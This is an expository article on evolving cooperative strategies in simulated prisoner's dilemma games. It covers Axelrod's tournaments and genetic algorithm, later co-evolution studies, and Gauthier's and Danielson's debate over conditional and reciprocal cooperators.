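# Evolving Moral Agents in Simulated Games

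## Games, strategies and simulated evolution

Since the early 1980s, researchers in political science, biology, economics and philosophy have used simulations to study how cooperation can arise among agents that each pursue their own score. They write small programs, each with a fixed rule for treating others, and let the programs play games against one another. The better a rule scores, the more copies it gets in the next generation. After hundreds or thousands of generations, the researchers check whether the surviving rules cooperate, share gains evenly or punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who started much of this work, called his subject the evolution of cooperation. The philosopher Peter Danielson went further and titled his 1992 book on the subject *Artificial Morality*.

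*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the problem in both biology and engineering. In biology, it is unclear why selection has not removed creatures that put themselves at a disadvantage to help others. In engineering, autonomous agents that respond to individual rewards have little incentive to behave well as a group. In both fields, what benefits the individual differs from what benefits the group, and the standard model of this conflict is a two-player game.

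### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, police hold two suspects in separate cells, and a prosecutor tells each that confessing will bring a shorter sentence, whatever the partner does. The mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story around 1950 to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, part of the documentation for the Axelrod software library for running such games, gives the prison terms. If both keep silent, each serves two years. If both confess, each serves four. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five. Subtracting the years from five gives the payoffs that most of the literature uses. Silence counts as cooperating with the partner, and confession as defecting.

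| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's. The payoffs are T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for Column. Two players who each reason correctly about their own payoff therefore get 1 each, when mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each.

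Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

Writers on repeated play usually add a further condition, 2R > T + S, which holds here because 6 > 5. Without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating steadily, and it would be unclear what "cooperation" meant in the game.

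The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised October 2025) gives an example of the game without prisoners, in which two people each own a cap and would prefer the other's. Each does best by keeping their own cap and also receiving the other's, but both prefer a swap to no swap. Any exchange without an enforcer has the same structure. This is one reason the philosopher David Gauthier made the game central to his account of morality, which he saw as a device by which people get past such situations.

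### Repetition and Tit for Tat

The game changes when the same two players meet again, because each can respond to what the other did before. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, pointed out that it matters whether the players know when the game will stop.

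If both players know when the game will end, a simple argument rules out cooperation. In the last round nobody can retaliate, so both players defect. Knowing this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this backward induction. It is valid for players who share perfect confidence in each other's rationality, but that is a strong assumption, and real people in long games of fixed length mostly ignore the argument until the last few rounds.

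Theorists therefore usually assume that after each round the game continues with a fixed probability w. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* gives the expected number of rounds as 1/(1 − w) and a player's total as the sum of the round payoffs, each weighted by the chance of reaching that round. Players never know in advance that a round will be the last, so they have no final round from which to start backward induction.

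Now take Tit for Tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It is the simplest form of direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner as that partner has treated you. When is it a best reply to itself? Two copies of Tit for Tat cooperate in every round, and each expects

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

An unconditional defector scores 5 against Tit for Tat in the first round and 1 in every later round, a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Tit for Tat does at least as well against itself when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2.

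Alternating between defection and cooperation can exploit Tit for Tat better than constant defection does. A player who defects, cooperates while Tit for Tat retaliates, and then defects again collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − w²). Tit for Tat does at least as well against itself when 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, that is, when w ≥ 2/3. Between the two thresholds, alternation can still exploit Tit for Tat but constant defection cannot. At w = 0.6, a game lasts two and a half rounds on average. Against Tit for Tat, another Tit for Tat expects 7.5, a constant defector 6.5 and an alternating defector about 7.8.

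These two checks are enough because Tit for Tat's next move depends only on its opponent's last move. At any moment, it is about to either cooperate or defect. The opponent's prospects are the same each time one of these situations recurs, so some best reply always makes the same move in that situation. Such a reply leads to steady cooperation, steady defection or alternation. When w is at least 2/3, neither defection nor alternation does better than cooperation, so Tit for Tat forms a Nash equilibrium with itself even when every possible strategy is allowed.

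For other payoffs, the thresholds are (T − R)/(T − P) against constant defection and (T − R)/(R − S) against alternation. The second fraction is below one exactly when 2R > T + S. Otherwise, alternators can invade Tit for Tat unless the players are certain to meet again.

### Many equilibria

This result does less for Tit for Tat than it may seem to. Two unconditional defectors also form a Nash equilibrium in the repeated game, for any w, since cooperating with someone who will always defect only loses points. A great many other pairs do too. The folk theorem of repeated games, in the form that *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) gives, guarantees equilibria at every possible level of cooperation, provided that each player gets at least the payoff for mutual defection. (The players must also be likely enough to meet again.)

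The theorem relies on a threat. Two players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each an average of more than 1 point per round if each follows the pattern as long as the other does, and defects forever after the first departure. A player who departs then gains a few points once but gives up points in every later round.

The pattern need not be fair. Suppose Row always cooperates while Column defects in every third round. Row averages 2 and Column about 3.7, and if the game is likely enough to go on, Row still does better to put up with this than to rebel and get 1 from then on. This arrangement can be sustained as a Nash equilibrium, just as even-handed cooperation can. Stricter tests do not help much. One of them, subgame perfection, requires that the threats themselves be worth carrying out, but a version of the folk theorem holds for it too. Tit for Tat generally fails this test,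 because after a single slip by an otherwise faithful partner, the injured player would do better to overlook the slip than to start alternating retaliation.

Biologists instead ask whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once it is common, a rare alternative cannot displace it. John Maynard Smith stated the condition in terms of V(i, j), the payoff to strategy i when it plays j. Strategy i is stable if, for every other strategy j, either V(i, i) > V(j, i), or the two are equal and V(i, j) > V(j, j). In other words, j must do worse against i than i does against itself, or do equally well against i but worse against itself than i does against j.

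Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton claimed in 1981 that Tit for Tat meets Maynard Smith's condition, but according to *Game theory in biology*, others soon noticed that it does not. In a population of Tit for Tat players, a player who always cooperates gets 3 per round, as does everyone else in every possible pairing. Selection therefore does not hold its numbers down. Every strategy in the repeated game has neutral mutants like this, which behave just as the natives do as long as only natives and mutants are present. If all strategies may enter, no strategy meets the condition.

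Yet *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* correctly calls both Tit for Tat and constant defection evolutionarily stable, because it considers a population with only those two strategies. Bendor and Swistak (1995) examined the conflicting claims in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, and much of the disagreement disappears once the definition of stability and the permitted rivals are specified for each claim. Their own weaker condition, which lets an invader survive so long as it does not drive out the natives, can be met, but by too many strategies. When future meetings are likely enough, some strategy that is stable in this weaker sense supports any degree of cooperation from none to full. They did find that some strategies are more robust than others. No population can resist every invading group as large as itself, but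 strategies that are never the first to defect and that retaliate at once come close to that limit as w approaches one. The result assumes that players never make mistakes.

So the theory identifies many arrangements that could last, but not which of them a population will reach. That depends on the population's starting mix of strategies, which new strategies arise, and how a strategy's success affects the number of agents using it. A simulation can vary all three.

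### Tournaments, replication and breeding

In *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists* (1981), Axelrod asked under what conditions cooperation will emerge "in a world of egoists without central authority". His best-known method was a contest in which game theorists submitted programs for the repeated game, and each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for Tat, entered by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, got the highest total score. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received more than sixty from people who now knew what had won, and Tit for Tat won again. In the first contest, the top eight places went to the eight entries that were never the first to defect, which Axelrod called nice strategies. Tit for Tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match, since it never defects more often than its opponent does. It got the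 highest total by getting many different partners to cooperate. That total depends on which other programs are entered, and Tit for Tat has not always come first in later contests with other entrants.

In a tournament, all entrants are equally common. Axelrod next let each strategy's share of the population change according to its score, using the replicator dynamics. If a strategy has share p and average score (its fitness) V₁, and the whole population's average score is V, then the strategy's share in the next generation is p × V₁/V. Strategies that score above average therefore become more common, and those that score below it become rarer.

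For example, suppose a population contains only Tit for Tat players and unconditional defectors, and everyone plays everyone else for exactly ten rounds. Two Tit for Tat players score 30 each, and two defectors score 10 each. When a defector meets a Tit for Tat player, the defector scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. The Tit for Tat player scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 9. If Tit for Tat makes up a share x of the population, its average score is 30x + 9(1 − x), and the defectors' average is 14x + 10(1 − x). Tit for Tat scores higher when x is greater than 1/17, or about 6% of the population.

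The tipping point is thus 1/17 of the population, or just under 6%. At 5%, Tit for Tat averages 10.05 against the defectors' 10.2, and its share falls to about 4.9% in the next generation and keeps falling. At 10%, it averages 11.1 against 10.4, and its share rises to 10.6%. Growth is slow at first because most meetings are still with defectors. Tit for Tat takes thirteen generations to get from 10% past one half, but only three more to pass 90%. With n rounds, the tipping point is 1/(2n − 3), which is about half a percent of the population at a hundred rounds and a third at three rounds. Either strategy is secure once it is common, and a lone Tit for Tat player among defectors always loses ground.

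*Twenty Years on* (Hoffmann, 2000) reports that when Axelrod ran this process on his tournament entries, reciprocating strategies made up about 75% of the population after a thousand generations, with Tit for Tat the most common. According to Hoffmann, the method's main weakness is that the replicator dynamics can only change the proportions of strategies already in the population, and cannot add a new one or revive one that has died out. In the ten-round example, a program that played Tit for Tat for nine rounds and then defected would earn 32 from each Tit for Tat player, against the 30 they earn from one another, and it would spread. Tit for Tat looks safe there only because nobody included that program. Hoffmann reports that when John Nachbar simulated two-round and six-round games in 1992, with players whose memories were as long as the game, the populations ended in mutual defection.

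A genetic algorithm can introduce new strategies. This search procedure writes each candidate as a string of symbols, keeps the high scorers, and makes new candidates by recombining and altering them. For example, three letters can describe a player: its opening move, its reply to cooperation and its reply to defection. Tit for Tat is then CCD, the unconditional cooperator is CCC, and a suspicious variant of Tit for Tat that opens with a defection is DCD. If DCD and CCC are cut after the first letter and their ends swapped, one of the offspring is CCD, so Tit for Tat appears in a population that did not contain it. Mutation, which occasionally flips a letter at random, could also have produced it directly from CCC.

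With three letters there are only eight possible players, too few to need a search. But a player that responds to both sides' moves over the last two rounds needs sixteen letters for its replies alone, which gives 65,536 possible players, and each further round of memory makes the number far larger. Axelrod applied the method to the prisoner's dilemma in 1987, first breeding strings against a fixed set of opponents and then letting the strings play one another, so that each generation changed the conditions for the next. The approach is still in use. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, from June 2026, combines a genetic search with reinforcement learning, in which programs adjust their play by trial and error.

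### Artificial morality as a research programme

Danielson chose the name "artificial morality" as a parallel to artificial intelligence. In his encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality*, he says that cognitive science had learned from attempts to build intelligence, and he hoped moral philosophy might learn from attempts to build moral agents. He traces speculation about such agents to Thomas Hobbes, and the idea of implementing them in machines to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and a sketch of "ethical robots" that the cyberneticist Warren McCulloch published in 1965. He considers Axelrod's tournament the breakthrough. Entrants had to accept that a program could specify everything relevant about a player, which put a moral problem in a form anyone could test. The tournament also started with many agents at once, whereas early artificial intelligence had mostly dealt with one.

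The research programme set out to answer several questions. Can a program behave morally, at least in a game simple enough to state exactly? How does moral behaviour relate to rational choice, given that players in a prisoner's dilemma all do worse when they all make the rational move? And what happens if somebody builds the ideal agents that supporters of different ethical theories describe and lets them interact?

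Danielson's expectations changed over time. In his 1992 book, he looked for agents that could cooperate rationally in a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, which orthodox game theory holds to be impossible. To make this work, he let programs inspect one another before they moved. Later work by the economist Ken Binmore and the philosopher Brian Skyrms set a more modest goal for ethics. On Danielson's later view, Tit for Tat's success shows only that it is rational to play if enough others do, and the same is true of infinitely many other strategies. He calls each of these a feasible moral norm. The task is then to choose among them, which he considers harder than finding a single best principle. Evolutionary simulation appealed to him partly for this reason. It tests many simpler agents instead of working out what a perfectly informed, perfectly rational agent would do, which suits a subject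 whose schools have long argued over first principles.

He also reports that simulations and experiments in this field tend to favor reciprocity and fairness over altruism, because altruism alone does not solve the usual social dilemmas. This may be a discovery about morality, or it may be a consequence of studying morality through games of exchange, which hardly ever include a player with nothing to give back.

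Danielson distinguishes engineering from science. An engineer wants a program that behaves well, whether or not it works the way people do, much as the chess computer Deep Blue won without revealing much about human thought. A moral scientist also wants realism and has to check the model against human subjects. Danielson raises a larger difficulty for both, which is that a simulation's assumptions are in its code, where they are hard to find and criticise. In the computer game SimCity, for example, the player sets taxes and transport policy, but the program decides how the citizens respond. Even the ten-round example assumes that nobody errs, everybody meets everybody, and only two strategies exist.

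## Axelrod's 1987 genetic algorithm for the prisoner's dilemma

In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) used a genetic algorithm, a method from the computer scientist John Holland, to evolve players from random strings of letters.

Axelrod found that eight of the 62 entries in his second tournament could represent the rest, because a rule's scores against those eight accounted for 98% of the variance in tournament scores. He therefore had every evolving player face the same eight representatives, which never changed. A player's fitness was a weighted average of its eight scores, with weights chosen to match its score against the whole field as closely as possible.

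### The seventy genes

Axelrod considered players that remember the last three rounds and never choose at random. A round has four possible outcomes for a player, labeled by their payoffs: R if both cooperate, S if only the player cooperates, T if only the opponent does, and P if both defect. Three rounds therefore have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a list of 64 letters, each C (cooperate) or D (defect), specifies the player's next move after each one.

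In the first round there is no history to look up, so Axelrod added six letters, which he called premises, giving both players' moves in three imaginary rounds before the game. The premises determine the first move, affect the second and third, and then drop out of the player's memory.

With 70 letters there are 2⁷⁰ possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10²¹. A computer that had checked a hundred of them every second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4% by now. (Axelrod put it at under 1%, which makes no difference to his point.)

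Golbeck's *Evolving Strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma* includes a complete table for one randomly generated player, with entries numbered from 0 (six C's, three rounds of mutual cooperation) to 63 (six D's). The numbering makes it easier to look up a move by hand. If R, S, T and P count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the last three rounds were a, b and c with the oldest first, the player's next move is at entry 16a + 4b + c. Suppose both players cooperated, then the opponent defected, and then the player retaliated while the opponent went back to cooperating. The history is R, S, T, so the next move is at entry 0 + 4 + 2 = 6. If that entry is C, the player cooperates. If the opponent cooperates too, the history becomes S, T, R, and the next move is at entry 16 + 8 + 0 = 24.

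In this notation, Tit for Tat's table is the pair CD written out 32 times, because the opponent cooperated in the last round exactly when c is 0 or 2, which makes the entry number even. A Tit for Tat player copies the opponent's moves, so once the game is under way only 16 of the 64 histories can occur, and the other 48 letters could be anything. About 2.8 × 10¹⁴ different tables therefore play exactly like Tit for Tat from then on, which gives the search a much better chance of finding one than the size of the space suggests.

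*Evolving Personalities in Chaos* (2026) uses a shorter version of this encoding, with two rounds of memory and 18 genes. Sixteen genes cover the possible histories, and the other two set the first two moves directly, in place of premises.

### One generation

Each population had twenty players, which began as random strings. In every generation, each player played a 151-move game against each of the eight representatives, for a total of about 24,000 moves. The average game in the tournament was also 151 moves long.

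Players then reproduced according to their scores. A player with an average score got one mating, one a standard deviation above the average got two, and one a standard deviation below got none. The program paired the parents at random and each pair produced two offspring, which kept the population at twenty. Axelrod notes that breeding only from the best players would raise the next generation's scores fastest, but would soon leave the population with too little variety to improve further.

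Offspring differ from their parents through mutation and through crossover, which cuts the parents' strings and swaps the pieces. Axelrod illustrates crossover with one parent that has 70 C's and another that has 70 D's. A cut after the third letter gives one child CCC followed by 67 D's, and the other DDD followed by 67 C's.

How these children play depends on the order of the genes. Suppose the table comes first, numbered as above, and the six premises come last. The first child's premises are all D, so it uses entry 63 and defects. It also defects on every later move, because it could reach its three C entries only if it had already cooperated. It therefore plays exactly like its defecting parent.

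The second child behaves like neither parent. Its premises are all C, so it reads entry 0 and defects. Against an unconditional cooperator, it repeats a cycle of two defections and three cooperations, earning 19 points every five rounds where steady cooperation would earn 15. Against an unconditional defector, it defects once, then cooperates and scores nothing for the rest of the game. Selection can now favor or eliminate this combination according to how well it scores.

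Axelrod set the mutation rate so that, on average, half a letter per string flipped each generation, or about ten of the population's 1,400 letters. Each run lasted fifty generations, so it tried at most a thousand of the 10²¹ possible strategies. He made forty runs under identical conditions to see how much the outcome varied.

### Rules that resemble Tit for Tat

The median member of the evolved populations scored as well as Tit for Tat, the best of the tournament entries. Most of the evolved rules also played like it, making the choice that Tit for Tat would have made 95% of the time. Axelrod found five behaviours in the vast majority of the evolved players:

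| Axelrod's name | Last three rounds, oldest first | Entry | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't rock the boat | R, R, R | 0 | C |
| Be provocable | R, R, S | 1 | D |
| Accept an apology | T, S, R | 36 | C |
| Forget | S, R, R | 16 | C |
| Accept a rut | P, P, P | 63 | D |

The first of the five patterns keeps cooperation going, and the second punishes an unprovoked defection at once. The third and fourth return to cooperation after it has been disrupted. The fifth keeps the player from losing points by cooperating with an opponent who will not cooperate.

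Tit for Tat would make the same moves as the evolved players in all five situations, but it would rarely reach the third or fourth, because both histories include a defection that the player answered by cooperating, which Tit for Tat never does. The letters for those two histories could therefore matter only to players that sometimes cooperated after a defection, or that had such a history as their premises.

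Like Tit for Tat, most of the evolved rules achieved almost complete mutual cooperation with seven of the eight representatives. They did poorly against the eighth, Adjuster, which varies its rate of defection to test how much the other player will tolerate.

### Rules that exploit

In eleven of the forty runs, the population did substantially better than Tit for Tat. Axelrod's threshold for this was a median score of 450, while Tit for Tat scored 428 against the same eight opponents. Mutual cooperation in all 151 rounds earns 453 points, but it cannot be sustained against Adjuster, one of the eight, so a rule can hardly reach 450 without averaging more than three points a round against at least one opponent.

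These rules broke Axelrod's principle, drawn from his tournaments, that a strategy should be nice. They always defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, then chose what to do next from the opponent's response. They kept defecting against the one representative that could be exploited. With most of the others, they made a series of moves that amounted to an apology and led to mutual cooperation. They lost some cooperation with two representatives, but gained more than they lost. No tournament entry had been able to tell opponents apart, exploit the weak one and avoid serious trouble with the rest.

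One weak opponent is enough to raise the average by 22 points. If the eight opponents counted equally, that would take 176 extra points. A player who defects for a whole game against an opponent who always cooperates earns 302 points more than mutual cooperation would bring.

Only about a quarter of the runs found these rules. Axelrod's explanation is that reciprocity is a local maximum, where every small change makes things worse. A player that resembles Tit for Tat can easily mutate to defect on the first move, but it then loses points unless it already has other genes that use what the opening defection reveals. Once a population was doing as well as Tit for Tat, such a mutant rarely survived long enough for those genes to appear.

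The premises caused a similar lock-in. They became fixed early, and differently from run to run, because the rest of the table could adapt only once the opening was settled. Someone who watched a single run might have mistaken its premises for an adaptation and concluded that reciprocity was the best strategy available.

Crossover seems to have helped populations do substantially better than Tit for Tat. Eleven of the forty populations with crossover did so, compared with five of forty in further runs where each child had only one parent. Axelrod calls the difference significant on a one-tailed test at the 5% level, but it only just passes, and a two-tailed test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.09. The benefit of crossover is therefore plausible but not well established.

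Axelrod did not consider the exploiters better than Tit for Tat in general. They had adapted to eight opponents in fixed proportions, and he thought they would probably do badly elsewhere. He also pointed out that their success would not last if each opponent's numbers depended on its score, as in his earlier replicator simulations. The representative they exploited would become rarer, and they would have no one from whom to regain the points lost through their opening defections.

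Axelrod's runs show a problem with trying to evolve moral agents by selecting for score. All forty runs used the same selection rule, which did not favor cooperation as such. Most populations became reciprocators because reciprocity scored well against these opponents and was easy to reach. Where chance led to a higher-scoring strategy, selection kept that too, although it depended on exploiting an opponent.

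### When the population is its own environment

In ten more runs, Axelrod removed the representatives and had each player meet the nineteen others in its population. A strategy that did well now became a more common opponent, so its success changed the environment.

Cooperation fell at first. Players with random tables did not respond consistently to their opponents, and the best reply to an unresponsive player is to defect. As defection spread, everybody's scores dropped. After ten or twenty generations the trend reversed. Some players had evolved to reciprocate cooperation, and they did very well with each other while losing little to defectors. As these players became more common, the average score rose.

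These runs had no permanent target like the weak representative, because exploitable players left fewer offspring. That is probably why the typical result was reciprocity rather than exploitation. But ten runs with a population of twenty cannot show whether reciprocity would last.

In *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness" in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, based on a 2004 undergraduate thesis, Hourigan and Eck ran larger populations than Axelrod's for much longer. Their hundred players were finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states (here twenty). Each state sets a move and determines which state comes next. John Miller had bred such automata in a 1989 Santa Fe Institute working paper. Averaged over a hundred trials, mutual cooperation fell during the first fifty generations, as in Axelrod's runs, then rose to about 450,000 of a possible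 495,000 rounds per generation.

Niceness was much less steady. In a trial of 5,000 generations, the share of nice players swung between almost none and almost all. Hourigan and Eck explain this by distinguishing nice players that retaliate from those that do not. When everyone cooperates, the two kinds score the same, so selection does not preserve retaliation. They tested how readily players answered a defection and found that this ability could drift up or down while niceness stayed near 100%. Defectors can easily exploit a population that has lost it.

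*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that for every Nash equilibrium, some sequence of mutants can destabilize it. Populations with an unlimited range of strategies therefore keep moving between equilibria with different levels of cooperation.

As a remedy, Hourigan and Eck turned 15% of the population into unconditional defectors in every generation, so that failing to retaliate always lowered a player's score. In the trial they show, niceness settled near its new maximum of 85% after about 1,700 generations. In other trials it stayed at zero, perhaps because no player in the initial population was close to nice. They then ran twelve populations in a ring, with occasional migration between neighbors. One population stabilized at generation 80, and niceness spread around the ring until the last stabilized at generation 800. Without migration, some of the twelve never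 stabilized.

Darwen and Yao (1995) had earlier found the same weakness in *On evolving robust strategies for iterated prisoner's dilemma*. Cooperation almost always came to dominate their co-evolving populations, but some populations consisted of naive cooperators. When a defecting strategy appeared, it exploited them and the average score collapsed, recovering only when less naive cooperators emerged. To address this, Darwen and Yao had every player also play against one strong, unchanging opponent from outside the population. The resulting strategies did better against that opponent and also against opponents they had never met.

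Golbeck's runs were far longer, at 200,000 generations, and make selection look less effective. She started populations from unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, random players, Tit for Tat and Pavlov (a strategy that repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and switches after scoring 0 or 1). All five ended with 80% to 82% of the score for full mutual cooperation. She concludes that they had all learned to cooperate with cooperators and resist defectors. But when she switched selection off, the populations still scored 75%, the score expected from random play (2.25 points a round out of 3). Her unevolved Tit for Tat players also scored only about 80%, so in this set-up the score barely distinguishes reciprocity from random play.

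In *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, Chong, Tiňo and colleagues scored each player on its average result against a random sample of strategies instead of against the evolving population. The resulting players did increasingly well against strategies in general, without the large swings of ordinary co-evolution. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) also uses a broad field, training tournament strategies against more than 170 opponents. Testing against many strategies does not by itself favor cooperation. Chong and colleagues note that if a match counts only as a win or a loss, and a tie counts as a loss for both players, unconditional defection does best whatever the mix of opponents. Tit for Tat would win no matches under this rule because it never outscores its opponent.

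### Selecting for cooperation directly

All of these studies based fitness on points and observed whether cooperation emerged. Finocchiaro and Mathias (2020), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, made cooperation part of the fitness measure. They bred players under different goals, including maximizing one's own score, maximizing it while minimizing the opponent's, and maximizing it together with the number of rounds of mutual cooperation. They did not have to decide how many points a cooperative round was worth, because their algorithm ranks one player above another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. When neither ranks higher, it tends to keep both.

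Finocchiaro and Mathias then entered the evolved players in a thousand tournaments alongside 17 standard strategies, including Tit for Tat, and counted only each player's own points. The players with the best average used Axelrod's 64-entry table as their strategy and had been selected for both their own score and mutual cooperation. Six of the top fifteen types had the same two goals. Players selected for mutual cooperation alone did so badly that Finocchiaro and Mathias left them out of the results. These players probably did badly because they gained nothing by retaliating, since a round with a defector counted as zero whether they cooperated or not.

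This does not answer Axelrod's question of whether cooperation can emerge among egoists, because the experimenters put a preference for cooperation into the selection rule. It shows that such a preference need not lower a player's score, provided the rule also rewards that score. The result held only while players made no mistakes. When Finocchiaro and Mathias reversed 5% of all moves at random, during both evolution and testing, the top five types had all evolved under selfish goals. Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, found much the same in evolving automata. As errors became more likely, the surviving automata became simpler, less inclined to reciprocate cooperation and less tolerant of defections.

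## Danielson's virtuous robots and the reciprocal cooperator

The players Axelrod bred could respond only to an opponent's earlier moves. A single game has none, so such players cannot make their cooperation conditional and do best to defect. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that cooperation can be rational even in a single game if people can often tell how others are disposed to act. Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992) turned this argument into computer programs and added a rule that outscores the one Gauthier defended.

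### Gauthier's conditional cooperator

Gauthier considers a self-interested person who chooses a disposition, meaning a standing policy for dealing with others, instead of a single move. A straightforward maximizer always takes the higher payoff and so defects in every prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people who will cooperate in return and defects on everyone else. Later writers often call this agent a conditional cooperator.

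In *Two Gauthiers?*, Duncan MacIntosh outlines Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally toward others who share it, because that brings the highest payoff anyone can realistically get from them. Second, once a person has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. If both steps hold, Gauthier has shown that self-interest alone gives people a reason to follow moral rules.

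The first step is easy to check if people are transparent, meaning that everyone can read everyone else's disposition perfectly. With payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, conditional cooperators get 2 from one another, while a defector gets 1 from everyone except unconditional cooperators. But Gauthier assumed only that people are translucent, so others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

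Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in a population that otherwise consists of defectors. Let p be the chance that two conditional cooperators recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a defector manages to exploit a conditional cooperator. In all other meetings both sides defect and get 1. The expected payoffs are then

conditional cooperator: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

defector: 1 + 2rq.

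A conditional cooperator's payoff rises from 1 to 2 when it cooperates with another of its kind and falls from 1 to 0 when a defector exploits it. A successful defector gets 3 instead of 1. The conditional cooperator does better than the defector when p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r, where p is the probability of recognition, q is the probability of exploitation, and r is the share of the population that cooperates conditionally. If that share is half, recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation, and if it is a tenth, more than eleven times as likely. So whether Gauthier's disposition is advantageous depends on how well people judge one another and on how many others already have it.

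The step from having a disposition to acting on it has drawn more objections. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Derek Parfit (2001) imagines two transparent people on a desert island. One becomes disposed to carry out threats and tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other might be better off becoming disposed to ignore threats, since there is little point in threatening such a person. But if the bomber makes the threat anyway, ignoring it gets both of them killed. Parfit concludes that a disposition can be worth having even when it is not rational to act on it.

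Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises the same difficulty. At midnight, a wealthy expert at judging intentions will pay someone a million dollars if she believes he intends to drink a toxin the next morning, which would make him ill for a day. By morning he already has the money, so he has no reason to drink, and he can foresee this the night before. The sociologist Shepley Orr, reviewing a 1998 volume that Danielson edited, reports that Kavka and Michael Bratman think the person cannot rationally form the intention to drink, while Gauthier thinks he can. A conditional cooperator is in a similar position once the other player has recognized it and is about to cooperate.

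Danielson's programs do not settle this dispute, because a program carries out whatever rule it contains and cannot reconsider it later. A tournament can show which rules score well, but not whether a person who could still reconsider would be rational to follow them.

### A tournament of principles

Danielson wrote his mutually transparent agents in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules from which the computer tries to derive answers to questions. He insisted on a game played only once because he did not count reciprocity in repeated games as moral. He aimed to justify morality without assuming any moral ideas, by showing that agents who constrain themselves can do better than those who do not.

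In *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, Lothar Philipps (1994) describes the gap that Danielson found in Gauthier's reasoning. A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate, but it gains nothing by cooperating with people who would cooperate whatever it did. Danielson therefore proposed the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with those whose cooperation depends on its own and defects against everyone else. Philipps illustrates the difference with two merchants. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the buyer bargains.

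Using the same values of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the table gives each type's payoff when it meets every type once, including its own.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
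| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The reciprocal cooperator and the conditional cooperator get the same payoff against every type except the unconditional cooperator. The reciprocal cooperator defects against that type and gets 3, while the conditional cooperator gets 2, so the reciprocal cooperator wins overall by one point. Without the unconditional cooperators, the two would tie at 5 and the defector would have 3.

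The margin also disappears over time if more successful types become more common. If each type starts with a quarter of the population and the shares follow the replicator dynamics, unconditional cooperators fall to 16% after one generation and below 1% after five. Selection favors Danielson's reciprocal cooperators over Gauthier's conditional cooperators only while there are unconditional cooperators to exploit. After that, the two types do equally well, and they settle at about 58% and 42% of the population, respectively.

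### The moral monster

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator is a "moral monster", and Danielson devoted a chapter, "A Moral Monster?", to the charge. According to Philipps, Danielson answered with an argument about what happens to a society over time, rather than falling back on the claim that his rule is more rational. Conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators and one another. Because defectors live off unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators indirectly support defectors too. Reciprocal cooperators drive out both unconditional cooperators and defectors, like a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes have nothing to eat.

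The replicator dynamics partly support this. If the population again starts with a quarter unconditional cooperators and a quarter defectors, but the other half are all conditional cooperators, defectors take six generations to fall below 10%. They take four when reciprocal cooperators replace half of the conditional cooperators. Tolerance slows the defectors' decline, but they still die out.

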